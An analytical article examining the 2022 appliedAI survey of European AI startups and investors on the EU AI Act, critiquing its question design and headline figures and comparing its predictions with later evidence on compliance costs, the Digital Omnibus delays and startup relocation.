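# The 2022 appliedAI survey on the EU AI Act: did startups leave, and did investors turn away?

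## The survey and what its figures mean

In December 2022 the appliedAI Initiative, a Munich company that promotes the use of AI in European business, published a survey of 113 AI startups and 15 venture capital firms about the European Union's planned AI Act. Its best-known result was that 16% of the startups were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. Among the investors, 73% expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive. Both figures are weaker than they look, because the body of the report puts the first at around 12% and the second represents only about eleven investors.

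The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. *Assessing the Impact of Regulations and Standards on Innovation* (Tartaro, Smith and Shaw, 2023) describes the draft, which banned a few uses such as social scoring, required some systems to tell people they were dealing with AI, and placed no duties on the minimal-risk systems that make up most of the market. The heavy duties fell on high-risk systems, which include safety-related AI in products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or policing. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and secure. The provider also needs a quality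 management system and must pass a conformity assessment before it can sell the system. None of this was law in late 2022. The EU's member governments agreed their common position on 6 December, after the startups had answered the survey, and the European Parliament had yet to vote. The Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, an amendment agreed in 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

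### Who asked, and who answered

appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) lists six partner associations: the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), Hub France IA, AI Austria, AI Poland, AI Sweden and the Dutch NL AI Coalitie. Startup centres in Munich, Paris and Lyngby, Denmark, joined them. Some of these bodies have government backing, but all of them exist to help companies build or use AI, and the German association alone counted more than 400 AI companies in its network. They had an obvious interest in a lighter law and made no secret of it. The report ends with six requests to policymakers:

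- keep European competitiveness at the centre of the discussion;
- narrow the high-risk criteria until they catch only about 5% to 15% of systems;
- consider the position of startups that provide general-purpose AI (AI that can serve many tasks);
- clear bottlenecks, for instance in conformity assessments by outside bodies;
- make regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, attractive to innovators;
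- update the EU's coordinated plan for AI with startups in mind, and cut the cost of compliance.

An interest of this kind does not make the answers false. The organisers deserve credit for printing both questionnaires in full, which lets readers compare the headlines with the wording of the questions.

The startup survey ran from mid-October to mid-November 2022 in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. According to the slides appliedAI released alongside the report, the national associations helped distribute the questionnaire. It targeted "AI startups and other AI developing companies", so the 113 respondents may include firms that were not startups. The report does not give the number of firms invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated. The report states that nobody knows how many AI startups Europe has, and cites estimates ranging from about 500 in France,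 Germany and Sweden in 2020 to 1,600 across Europe, including the UK, in 2019. It also states that the survey did not control for how well respondents knew the Act.

Many respondents may have known little about the Act before the survey, which is a serious limit on its findings. The report says 65% of the startups had "familiarized themselves" with the Act beforehand, but the only question on prior knowledge in the printed questionnaire asks whether the respondent had heard of it. If the 65% comes from that question, about 40 of the 113 firms first learned of the law from the survey itself. They then had to predict within a few minutes what it would do to their business, using a short summary and links to the relevant annexes.

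### The question about leaving

By the time they reached the key question, respondents had rated the difficulty of seven requirements for high-risk systems and eight obligations of those who provide them. The question then recalled these burdens and asked what impact the respondent foresaw for the company and how it would respond. Respondents could tick more than one of six answers:

- **Positive impact:** the company embraces the obligations and believes they add value.
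- **Neutral impact:** the costs of compliance outweigh the benefits.
- **Not affected:** the company's AI is outside the Act's scope.
- **Slow down:** the obligations will impede development.
- **Shutdown:** the company will stop developing AI solutions.
- **Relocation:** the company relocates its AI activities to outside the EU.

The wording of the "neutral" answer is probably a drafting mistake. Its explanation describes a law whose costs exceed its benefits, which would be bad for the company. Respondents could therefore have chosen it either because they expected no overall effect or because they expected harm. The survey had no option for "don't know" or for a firm that expected to comply at some expense without slowing down.

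The survey offered the answers "We will stop developing AI solutions" and "We relocate our AI activities to outside the EU", with no option for firms that were only considering either step. The report nevertheless describes the firms that ticked these answers as ones that "consider" stopping or relocating. That may well be a more realistic description of what founders meant when they ticked a box about a law that did not yet exist. But a firm that was only considering a move had to overstate its position or leave the box empty, and the results cannot show which it did. The relocation answer also concerned only AI activities, which a company can move without moving its headquarters. The body of the report shortens this to "relocating outside the EU".

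Moving would not by itself have freed a startup from the law. Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reported the 16% and noted that the Act applies to systems placed on the EU market wherever the company is based. The questionnaire included the same information, but two questions after the one that produced the 16%. A startup that left and kept its European customers would have paid for the move as well as for compliance. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study from August 2022, concluded that for manufacturers that use AI, moving operations abroad would be very expensive, and only very large compliance costs would justify it.

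The slowdown figure changed meaning in a similar way. Respondents answered for their own firms, and in the body of the report 51% expect a slowdown in their own development work. In the executive summary, this becomes 50% who believe the Act will slow down AI innovation in Europe, a much larger claim that respondents were not asked about.

### 12% or 16%?

The executive summary gives the figure for stopping or relocating as 16%. Six pages later, the body gives it as "around 12%" and adds that about another 16% expect the Act to help their business. The discrepancy has at least three possible explanations.

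The two numbers could have different bases, since the 113 firms could tick several boxes and gave 142 answers. Eighteen answers would be 12.7% of the answers and 15.9% of the firms, close to both published figures, although 12.7% would normally round to 13%. The slowdown figure is a bigger problem. If 51% of the 142 answers were for a slowdown, that is about 72 answers, or 64% of the firms, but the summary gives 50%. Whoever wrote the summary would have had to convert one figure to a share of firms and not the one next to it. The conversion also assumes that no firm ticked both "shutdown" and "relocation".

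Alternatively, somebody may have copied the wrong line. The 16% for a positive effect is directly below the 12% in the body, and mixing up the two lines would explain why the slowdown figure is almost the same in the summary. If so, the survey's most quoted number is the share of startups that welcomed the Act.

The third possible explanation is that the summary kept a figure from an earlier count. The investor survey began while startups were still answering theirs, and the organisers told investors that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and about another 17% might be. The final figures were 33% and 15%, so the numbers did change as answers came in.

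The report's text does not give separate counts for the two answers, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. The figure represents between 12 and 18 companies on any of these readings.

The gap between 12% and 16% hardly matters statistically. If the 113 firms were a random sample, a result of 16% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 113) ≈ 0.068), a range from 9% to 23%. The true uncertainty is larger because the sample was not random. Firms heard of the survey through associations that were campaigning on the Act, and those that felt threatened had the most reason to fill it in. That probably pushed the figure up, by an unknown amount. Tartaro and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier Finnish interview study on AI in healthcare, whose participants also predicted that companies would relocate. They found that the study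 had interviewed no patients or doctors, and apparently too many entrepreneurs and lobbyists. Another large uncertainty, which the margin of error does not cover, is how many firms that tick such a box ever act on it.

### The other startup figures

A third of the startups classed their main product as high-risk, and another 15% were unsure. The report combines these into a range of "33% - 50%" and compares it with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. The upper end holds only if every unsure startup's product is high-risk. About 45% considered their product general-purpose AI, under a definition broad enough to include image recognition and pattern detection.

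Only 63 respondents estimated their costs, and half of them gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000. The report presents this as support for the Commission's own range, but the questionnaire had quoted the Commission's figures immediately before asking, so many respondents may have repeated them. About a fifth of the 63 expected to pay more than €330,000. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that 9.5% expected to pay more than €500,000, which would be six firms.

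Respondents also named American technology giants and startups outside the EU as the main winners. The question offered European startups, foreign startups and large cloud providers as options, and respondents who expected no winner had to write that in the free-text field for other answers.

### What the investors were asked

Fifteen firms answered the investor survey, and 73% expected European AI startups to lose competitiveness. That figure matches 11 out of 15, but the report's chart for this question lists 14 respondents, and no whole number out of 14 gives 73%. Even if the 15 investors had been chosen at random, the share among all investors could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to about nine in ten. The answer scale was fair, running from "significantly increase" to "significantly decline" with "remain about the same" in the middle.

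The briefing that came before it was less neutral. Only 60% of the investors knew the Act beforehand, and the report calls their knowledge superficial. The organisers therefore briefed them on costs and benefits, but also warned that any computer vision startup with several uses might count as high-risk, and passed on the interim figures of 38% and 17%. An investor who has just read that more than half of AI startups may face heavy regulation is likely to give a gloomier forecast than one who has read the Commission's figure of 5% to 15%.

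The question on moving investments is the weakest in the survey. Investors could choose to invest more in AI startups in Europe, AI startups outside Europe, or non-AI startups in Europe. Those who planned no change had only the "other" field. ActuIA reported that 15.8% of answers were for European AI startups, 36% for AI startups abroad and 42% for non-AI startups in Europe, which correspond to three, seven and eight of the 19 answers. Because investors could give more than one answer, the results don't show that 36% of the firms meant to send money abroad. The question also didn't cover how much money they would move, or when.

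The questions on valuation deserve more weight because they included a "no change" answer. In response to these, investors expected a high-risk label to reduce their likelihood of investing and a startup's valuation, and a low-risk label to improve both slightly. Whittaker reads the charts as showing that nine of the 15 investors would concentrate on low-risk startups and two on high-risk ones. That would move money between European startups, but not necessarily out of Europe. Some investors saw an advantage in the law. Herman Kienhuis of the AI fund Curiosity, for example, told Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) that compliance could be a selling point for high-risk products.

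### How the figures travelled

Most of those who repeated the survey worked from the executive summary. KI Bundesverband reprinted it, including the 16% figure. UnternehmerTUM, the Munich startup centre and one of the participants, added that the slowdown would be significant. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* presented the investors' forecast as fact in its headline and described the 16% as "an additional 16%" on top of the half who expected a slowdown. The published figures don't support that addition, because firms could tick both answers. The *Summary* by the lobby group Allied for Startups went furthest, predicting that investors would "inevitably" choose markets outside the EU.

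ActuIA took its figure of 12% from the body of the report, so both numbers were in circulation within days. Till Klein, who wrote the report with Andreas Liebl, used more careful wording than the summary when he told Science|Business that "some" startups were considering relocation and "a few" might stop working on AI. ActuIA reported that members of the European Parliament also received the data. In February 2023, Hub France IA's *Position paper sur l'orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023) cited the findings to the EU institutions as a warning of lost competitiveness and investment.

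### Claims that can be checked

Despite these faults, the survey's predictions can now be compared with several years of evidence. The comparison requires restating each prediction as a claim that could turn out false.

| Subject | What the survey reported | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share | 33% of startups, plus 15% unsure | The Act puts at least a third of AI startups in the high-risk class |
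| Compliance cost | Half of 63 estimates between €160,000 and €330,000; about a fifth higher | A high-risk provider pays at least €160,000 for its first product |
| Slowdown | 51% expected slower development | AI startups in the EU develop more slowly than they would have without the Act |
| Stopping or relocating | 16% in the summary, around 12% in the body | Roughly one AI startup in eight stops AI work or moves it out of the EU because of the Act |
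| Investors moving money | 15 of 19 answers favoured AI startups abroad or non-AI startups in Europe | Venture capital shifts away from European AI startups because of the Act |
| Gains for non-European firms | Respondents named US technology giants and startups outside the EU as main winners | Non-European AI companies gain ground on European ones because of the Act |

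## The law the startups feared and the law they got

The startups answered questions about a draft, so their predictions are reliable only to the extent that the final Act resembles it. Nearly every burden in the questionnaire applied to high-risk systems, so this section starts with the size of that class.

### How many systems are high-risk?

The survey's range of 33% to 50% and the 5% to 15% in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment could both be right, because they measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of all AI applications that would be high-risk, and used it to work out what outside testing would cost in total. The survey counted companies by their main product. Software for hospitals or recruiters is much more likely to be high-risk than the average AI application, because the average includes spam filters and product recommendations.

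The startups also chose their own risk classes under the Act, though few small companies have all the expertise this requires. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) write in *Self-Service or Not?* that applying the classes takes legal, technical and domain expertise.

appliedAI soon produced a better estimate. For appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study published that March, its staff classified 106 AI systems from a public library of business uses, with a method they had developed with partner companies. They judged 19 systems (18%) high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly prohibited. The remaining 42 (40%) were unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The results depended heavily on the field: nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk.

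Many of the unclear cases depended on how a single phrase in the draft was read. The classifiers could not tell, for example, whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is a "safety component" of that machine, or whether a company that looks for fraud because the law requires it is doing law enforcement. appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk class. It also reported that, in its discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed as though they could fall into the lower class. If they did, the high-risk share would be close to 18%, just above the Commission's upper limit.

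The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives a higher figure. It combines those 106 systems with 535 systems from a map of AI uses in Germany, which researchers in Kaiserslautern classified in 2023. Almost three in ten of the 641 systems were high-risk, and about one in ten were unclear. The institute warns that the high number of medical devices in the sample may not reflect the EU as a whole. These results make a share above 15% likely among companies that build AI, but they do not establish the survey's figure of a third. Both sets of classifications also predate an exemption in the final Act.

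### From the draft to the final text

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, such as hiring, that make a system high-risk. The Council, where the member governments negotiate, had already proposed a narrow exemption from this rule in late 2022. It covered systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The questionnaire referred startups to the annexes but did not mention this exemption, so some may have classified their systems as high-risk when the Council's draft would have exempted them.

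The European Parliament then added its own test of significant risk, according to the law firm CMS, and the exemption in the final Article 6(3) is broader than the Council's version. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that sorts incoming documents might qualify. A listed system that profiles people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, is always high-risk.

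The exemption does not cover medical devices and other regulated products. In the institute's database, 147 systems related to product law and 75 to the listed uses, so the exemption could exempt at most about a third of them. The classes also remain hard to apply. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still in draft in July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

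The rules on general-purpose AI changed more. The Council wanted to extend high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes. According to the questionnaire, a startup would have had to foresee such uses and give its customers the information they needed to comply. The survey's broad definition led 45% of the startups to think this applied to them. The final Act instead places its general-purpose duties on providers of the underlying models. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes these duties as less stringent than the high-risk ones, and the heaviest apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Most companies with a specialised image-recognition tool would not be providers of a general-purpose model.

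Some of the burden survived in another form, because a startup that adapts somebody else's model can become a model provider itself if the changes are large enough. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) describes a legal technology firm that adapts a model for each country and said it could not tell when the result becomes a new model.

Small firms gained less from the changes. The original proposal already included supervised test environments for them and required outside assessors to consider company size when setting fees. The final Act lets them use simpler technical documentation and caps their fines at a lower level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendment simplifies documentation further and extends the relief to somewhat larger companies. None of these measures exempts startups from the high-risk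 requirements.

### What applies in December 2026

The table shows when the main duties start. The dates come from summaries by the law firms CMS (2026), COBALT and Garrigues, and by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses; staff must understand the AI they work with | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
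| Telling people about chatbots and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the duties that startups rated in the survey, and no company has yet had to meet them under the AI Act. The amendment also takes machines out of the Act's full high-risk regime and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

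A law can affect companies before its duties start. Hacker and colleagues based their study on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Tiplu, a German medical software company, said that one of its developers had spent about a year and a half helping to prepare for the Act. Other companies said that customers were already asking about compliance, and Tiplu was seeing tenders that required compliance with any law that might apply in future. Some firms were waiting for authorities to be in place to enforce the rules. Up to late 2026, startups and investors could respond only to the prospect of the high-risk regime, so nobody has yet observed how they respond to it in force.

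### What compliance would cost

The survey's cost range of €160,000 to €330,000 combines two official estimates for a company of 50 people with one high-risk product:

- €193,000 to €330,050 for a company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling how it develops and checks its products;
- €159,000 to €202,000 for a company that already has such a system and needs only to upgrade and maintain it.

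appliedAI merged the two, so a company with no quality system that answered €165,000 counts as agreeing with the official estimate, even though the estimate that applied to it was much higher.

The figures come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) stressed that only a company starting without a quality system pays the full amount, and that later products cost less. It also put maintenance at €71,400 a year, a cost the questionnaire left out.

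The Commission's impact assessment put the cost far lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for a conformity assessment. The difference is mostly the cost of the quality system. Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, told Tech Monitor that this assumption only supported the objection that the law favours established companies. He had a point about startups. One French company wrote in the appliedAI survey that it had four people and nobody responsible for quality, so it could not estimate the cost.

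Later estimates are mostly in the same range or higher. The consultancy Intellera (2022) modelled the cost for small and medium-sized firms, and the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform summarises the result as €301,200, or €229,444 for firms that use EU-funded advice and test centres. A critical article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company whose AI tool falls under product safety law, with up to €150,000 a year after that. Actual prices are also starting to appear, with the certification body BSI (2025) charging €545 an hour for extra work on certificates under the Act. But most providers of listed high-risk systems can assess their own products, so an assessor's fees are of little use in estimating what they will spend.

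The interviews by Hacker and colleagues are more useful for understanding where the cost comes from. The German AI Association, one of the survey's partners, supported the study, and its companies had reason to stress the burden. Several nevertheless said that they already did much of what the Act requires. The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with a section of German banking rules, and Tiplu considered human oversight the only really new element. These companies complained about having to document the same work twice. The head of research at Empion, which makes AI for recruitment, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" for her own company but compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller ones.

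The medical startup profiled in the survey report shows how easily the costs of different laws can be confused. It expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 and wait about a year for certification of a tool that predicts brain pressure. Those costs came from the Medical Device Regulation, and the founder could not say what the AI Act would add. The claim that a high-risk provider pays at least €160,000 for its first product is plausible for a startup that builds a quality system from nothing but doubtful for a company that already has one. There are no actual costs yet to check it against.

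### What a company gains by moving

The Act binds anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, so a company that moves from Munich to Boston and keeps its German customers has the same duties as before. The Commission relied on this in 2021 when it wrote that there was "no reason" for investment to move abroad to serve Europe. Even Allied for Startups, which otherwise used the survey to warn of lost investment, made the same point directly after citing the survey's 16% figure.

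A company that sells a high-risk system only outside the EU does not have to meet the Act's requirements, even if it stays in Munich. A startup that wants to avoid them has to give up its European customers, and moving abroad as well would not reduce its obligations under the Act any further. For a company whose business is selling AI systems, relocation therefore makes sense only if the other country offers something else, such as more customers, better-paid staff or easier access to capital.

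Investors may give startups a reason to move. One told appliedAI that it had moved its first significant investment in a European high-risk AI startup to the US "just for the risk of this kind of regulations". It used a flip, which puts the startup under a new American parent company but may leave its staff where they are. Another advised founders to create an American parent to hold all their intellectual property. Neither step changes a startup's legal obligations when it sells in Europe. An investor might still prefer an American company because it is easier to sell or list on the stock market, or because it could leave the European market later with less disruption. These two anonymous answers came from a group of 15 firms, so they show that some investors thought this way, but not how many.

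Dropping the risky product is a simpler response than leaving. The medical startup was seriously considering giving up high-risk AI development to concentrate on music and other creative work. The Commission had foreseen in 2021 that companies might shift investment towards uses outside the Act's scope, and some of those interviewed by Hacker and colleagues said they were limiting or avoiding high-risk systems. The survey didn't include this option, so a startup with such a plan had to choose between "slow down", which understates the change, and "we will stop developing AI solutions", which overstates it.

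### Did the warning change the law?

appliedAI published the survey to influence the negotiations, and its March 2023 study said openly that it hoped negotiators would adopt its suggestions. Two of the survey's requests, narrower high-risk criteria and more consideration for startups that provide general-purpose AI, resemble changes in the final text. If the warning helped to bring those changes about, it also made its own prediction less likely to come true.

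There is some evidence that industry pressure softened the Act. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's view that industry lobbying produced the broad exemptions in Article 6(3). Civil society representatives interviewed by Hacker and colleagues also blamed lobbying for some of the delays in carrying out the law. One called it "hypocritical" for companies to cause delays and then cite them as a reason to reopen the debate.

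None of this evidence is specific to the appliedAI survey, and parts of the timeline count against a large role for it. The Council had its narrower exemption before the survey came out. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already argued in a March 2022 paper (Voss (2022)) that a quality system would cost small firms at least €400,000. ChatGPT, released less than two weeks before the survey, is a simpler explanation for the new focus on general-purpose models. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited missing technical standards, late appointments of national authorities, and the higher costs these could cause. It had consulted businesses, including a panel of small firms, but three years after the survey.

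The survey may well have contributed to a wider campaign that softened the Act, though no available document traces any clause to the survey. If the campaign did succeed, a low number of departures would not prove that the startups had misjudged the original draft. But negotiators did not agree on the final text until December 2023, so any startup that had meant its answer literally had a full year to leave while the stricter rules were still under consideration.

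## Did startups leave or stop developing AI?

The closest thing to a direct test is the German AI Startup Landscape, an annual vetted list of AI startups headquartered in Germany. Its publisher, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is a non-profit subsidiary of the company that published the survey. Andreas Liebl, who co-wrote the survey, was one of the institute's two directors in 2024. To be listed, a company needs at least two full-time staff, one of them with AI skills, and a business model that convinces the institute's experts and a jury made up mostly of venture capital firms. It stays on the list until it closes, is acquired, gives up AI, moves out of Germany or passes the age limit of ten years.

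The institute also reports why startups drop off its list, which gives a rough count of how many did what the survey's respondents said they would do. The table combines the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the institute's *German AI Startup Landscape*. The numbers for each reason are approximate because the institute gives them as percentages.

| | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
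| Startups on the earlier list | 304 | 508 | 687 |
| Dropped off | 42 | 41 | 65 |
| Moved headquarters abroad | None reported | 20 | 3 |
| Bankrupt or in liquidation | 16 | 4 | 42 |
| Changed product or company | 4 | None reported | None reported |
| Acquired or otherwise sold | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Too old for the list | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Newly added | 246 | 220 | 313 |
| Startups on the later list | 508 | 687 | 935 |

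In the 2025 figures, about three of 687 startups (0.4%) had moved their headquarters abroad within a year. The share was higher a year earlier, at about 20 of 508 (4%), and almost all of those startups went to the US. The 2023 edition reports no moves abroad, although its category for startups that "had shifted the product or the company" is vague enough to include some. The average over the three years is about 1.5% a year.

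The 20 departures came while the EU was settling the final text of the Act, and there were fewer in the first year after it entered into force. Some founders may have left in anticipation of the law, but the institute's explanation at the time was more about funding. In its press release *Deutsche KI-Startup-Landschaft 2024* (2024), it warned of increasing migration to the US, called funding the biggest challenge for AI startups, and said that no empirical data linked the number of startups to the Act. It did not publish the companies' reasons for moving.

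Closures rose from about four to about 42 in the latest year, and the institute doesn't give causes for these either. The high-risk duties had not started, so the full cost of meeting them cannot have bankrupted any of these startups. Some of the 42 may still have spent money preparing for the Act, or lost an investor who was afraid of it. Even with these closures, more than 90% of the 2024 startups were still on the list in 2025, which the institute calls an extremely high survival rate compared with other startups.

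If the three yearly rates for moves, closures and changes of product are combined over three years, about 17% of an original group would be gone. This is close to the survey's 16% but doesn't confirm it, because most of the 17% consists of bankruptcies, which happen to startups under any law. Without bankruptcies the figure is just under 6%, which still includes every company that moved for money, customers or family reasons.

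In 2025 the institute said it could observe no negative consequences for the founding of AI startups in Germany. It added that the evidence allows no definite conclusion about the Act, whether positive, negative or neutral, and that only long-term data could establish cause and effect. The same passage dates the Act's entry into force to August 2025, a year too late. Because the institute was so close to the survey, it had little reason to play down any harm, though it also has an interest in presenting German AI as a success.

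### What the list leaves out

A startup could move its AI developers abroad, keep its headquarters in Munich and stay on the list. That is a serious gap, because the survey asked about AI activities. The list may also fail to show when a startup has moved under a foreign parent company. The jury named Langdock, a Berlin company, among Germany's most promising AI startups in both 2024 and 2025, although its parent company was American until September 2026.

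Founders who set up abroad from the beginning never appear on the list. Starting abroad is the easiest way for someone who dislikes the Act to avoid being based in the EU, since there is no company to move yet. The institute also covers only Germany, one of the six countries in the survey, and its standards exclude many small firms. A broader list for the state of Hesse included 237 AI startups in 2025, according to *AI drives startup growth*, while the national list had about 56 there (6% of 935). It is unknown what happened to the other three quarters, and the Act should be hardest for small firms without a lawyer or a quality manager.

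New startups are easier to count than those that left or stopped developing AI. Germany Trade & Invest's *Germany Sets New Six-Month Start-Up Record* (2026) reports that 3,053 startups were founded in Germany in the first half of 2026, a record and 52% more than in the previous six months. Of these, 1,038 work with AI. The numbers come from the German Startups Association and the database Startupdetector. *AI Start-up Boom*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, put the earlier peak at just over 450 AI startups a year in 2017 and 2018, before a fall to around 310 in 2020.

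The two counts use different definitions, so the increase is probably smaller than it looks. ZEW counted companies whose business model is based on AI technology, while *More startups, less money* (Ring, 2026) reports that a third of all new German startups were using AI in some way in early 2026. The boom also has an obvious cause unrelated to regulation, since AI itself now makes it quicker and cheaper to start a company. The record rules out a collapse in new AI companies, but it cannot show whether there would have been 1,100 or 1,500 of them without the Act.

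### Many European startups do move to the US

The strongest evidence that startups leave the EU concerns successful companies and does not depend on the AI Act. *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025), from the European Investment Bank (EIB), takes its figures from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Between 2008 and 2021, nearly 30% of European unicorns (startups valued at more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters, mostly to the US. About 10% of EU scaleups (fast-growing startups) relocate abroad, around 85% of them to the US. The EIB lists AI and biotechnology among the sectors whose companies are most likely to leave.

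Nearly all of the unicorn moves happened before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so they are a baseline for what Europe loses without it. If one scaleup in ten leaves anyway, the 12% or 16% of surveyed startups that expected to leave or stop is not far above normal. The comparison is loose because the survey included companies much younger than a scaleup. Still, even if one in eight respondents had moved to the United States by now, the Act would not be the obvious explanation.

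More recent reports describe the same pattern without quantifying it. Novak (2026) writes in *Germany as founder nation* that German founders generally have little difficulty finding early investors, but that many startups still relocate in later growth phases, particularly to the US, where they can reach investors more easily and quickly. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom und Rüstung bringen Rekord bei Milliarden-Start-ups* (September 2026) reported that AI and defence had brought the number of German unicorns to a record, and that many of these companies were looking to list on foreign stock markets. A company can list abroad without moving its staff or headquarters, but these plans suggest that American capital is as strong a draw as ever.

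### Why founders think about leaving

In October 2026 Tanuja Randery, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Reuters that nearly four in ten European startups would consider leaving the region to grow. *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026) reported this as a possible mass exit. The exact figures, from a survey Amazon published earlier that year, are 38% of startups and 51% of the fastest-growing ones (*Majority of European businesses now use AI but startups signal early warning*). The research firm Strand Partners surveyed 34,000 respondents in 17 European markets for AWS, according to The Next Web's *AWS names 12 European AI startups*.

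Amazon sells cloud computing to these startups and would benefit from lighter European rules, so it has an interest in the result, much as appliedAI's partners did in 2022. The 38% also covers startups in general, and founders could truthfully say they "would consider relocating" without planning to move.

The reasons matter more than the total. *Is Europe too regulated to win the AI race* lists the main ones from the AWS research:

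- more funding elsewhere (56%);
- faster growth (50%);
- better access to global markets (46%);
- lower operating costs (45%).

Regulation is not among these four, but when the researchers asked what would persuade startups to stay, 65% chose a clearer and more proportionate regulatory environment, The Next Web reported. These results are compatible because founders can leave for money and still want simpler rules at home, and asking what Europe should change encourages answers about rules. A "regulatory environment" also includes tax, employment law and data protection, so the 65% figure does not show what startups think of the AI Act in particular.

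In most accounts, the main reason startups consider leaving is funding. Randery said that startups were reconsidering their location because they were not getting enough funding in Europe. A survey by the investor AVP found that 29% of European founders would consider moving their headquarters to the US, which IT Brief UK reported as part of a financing gap. Another reason is access to customers. The appliedAI Institute for Europe wrote in 2025 that limited access to international markets and the slow adoption of AI by German companies and government were keeping startups small. Moving closer to American buyers would help with both problems, regardless of the AI Act.

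Fragmented markets and the AI Act are harder to separate. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French company that makes software for online shops, complained in 2025 that regulators in the 27 member states interpret the Act differently, which makes compliance more expensive for companies without the budgets of big technology firms. He was criticizing the Act, but also repeating an old complaint that the EU's single market is still divided by country.

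The clearest case of someone blaming a move specifically on AI regulation is still the investor in the 2022 survey who flipped a high-risk startup to the US. This account should be taken seriously because it describes something the investor had already done. It also shows a weakness of the startup questionnaire, which asked companies about their own plans, whereas the investor drove this decision. However, if the startup's developers stayed in Europe, it did not relocate in the survey's sense.

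### Langdock's return

In September 2026 Langdock reversed one of these legal moves, bringing its parent company from the US to Germany at a cost of millions. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) called this "a highly unusual move" and reported that the company wants to become a "European hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud providers. Langdock also plans to invest in its own data centre for digital sovereignty, meaning European control over data and infrastructure, according to *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026). One German newspaper filed that agency report under the heading "against the trend".

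Langdock's decision shows that the AI Act did not stop a successful AI company from choosing a German parent two years after the law entered into force. But it is only one company, and the surprise in the press suggests that moves in the other direction are more common. If bringing a parent company home costs millions, most startups that have moved theirs abroad will probably keep it there, even if the rules that worried their investors turn out to be mild.

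### Slower work and safer products

A company that dislikes the Act has easier options than moving abroad. About half of the startups in the survey expected to slow down, which may well be their most accurate prediction, but it is also the hardest to check. One engineer at Tiplu spent more than a year preparing for the Act instead of working on the product. Nobody can observe what the engineer would otherwise have built, and a growing list of startups doesn't show how fast each of them works.

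It should be easier to see whether startups left a regulated field. The medical startup in the survey report, then about two years old, was thinking of giving up high-risk work for music and other creative projects. The founder told the interviewer that the creative work was "also fun, but it won't save lives". The startup's brain pressure tool was meant to warn intensive care staff early enough to treat a patient without invasive measures.

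In the interview, the AI Act appears to be the last of several burdens. The startup had already trained a model to predict how much blood a hospital would need, so that less would expire unused. It abandoned that project because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give it access to the necessary data. The founder said the AI Act added uncertainty on top of this and the cost of medical certification, because hospital lawyers would rather do nothing than do something wrong. Explaining the law to hospitals also took time away from development, the founder said. appliedAI did not name the company, so there is no way to know what it decided.

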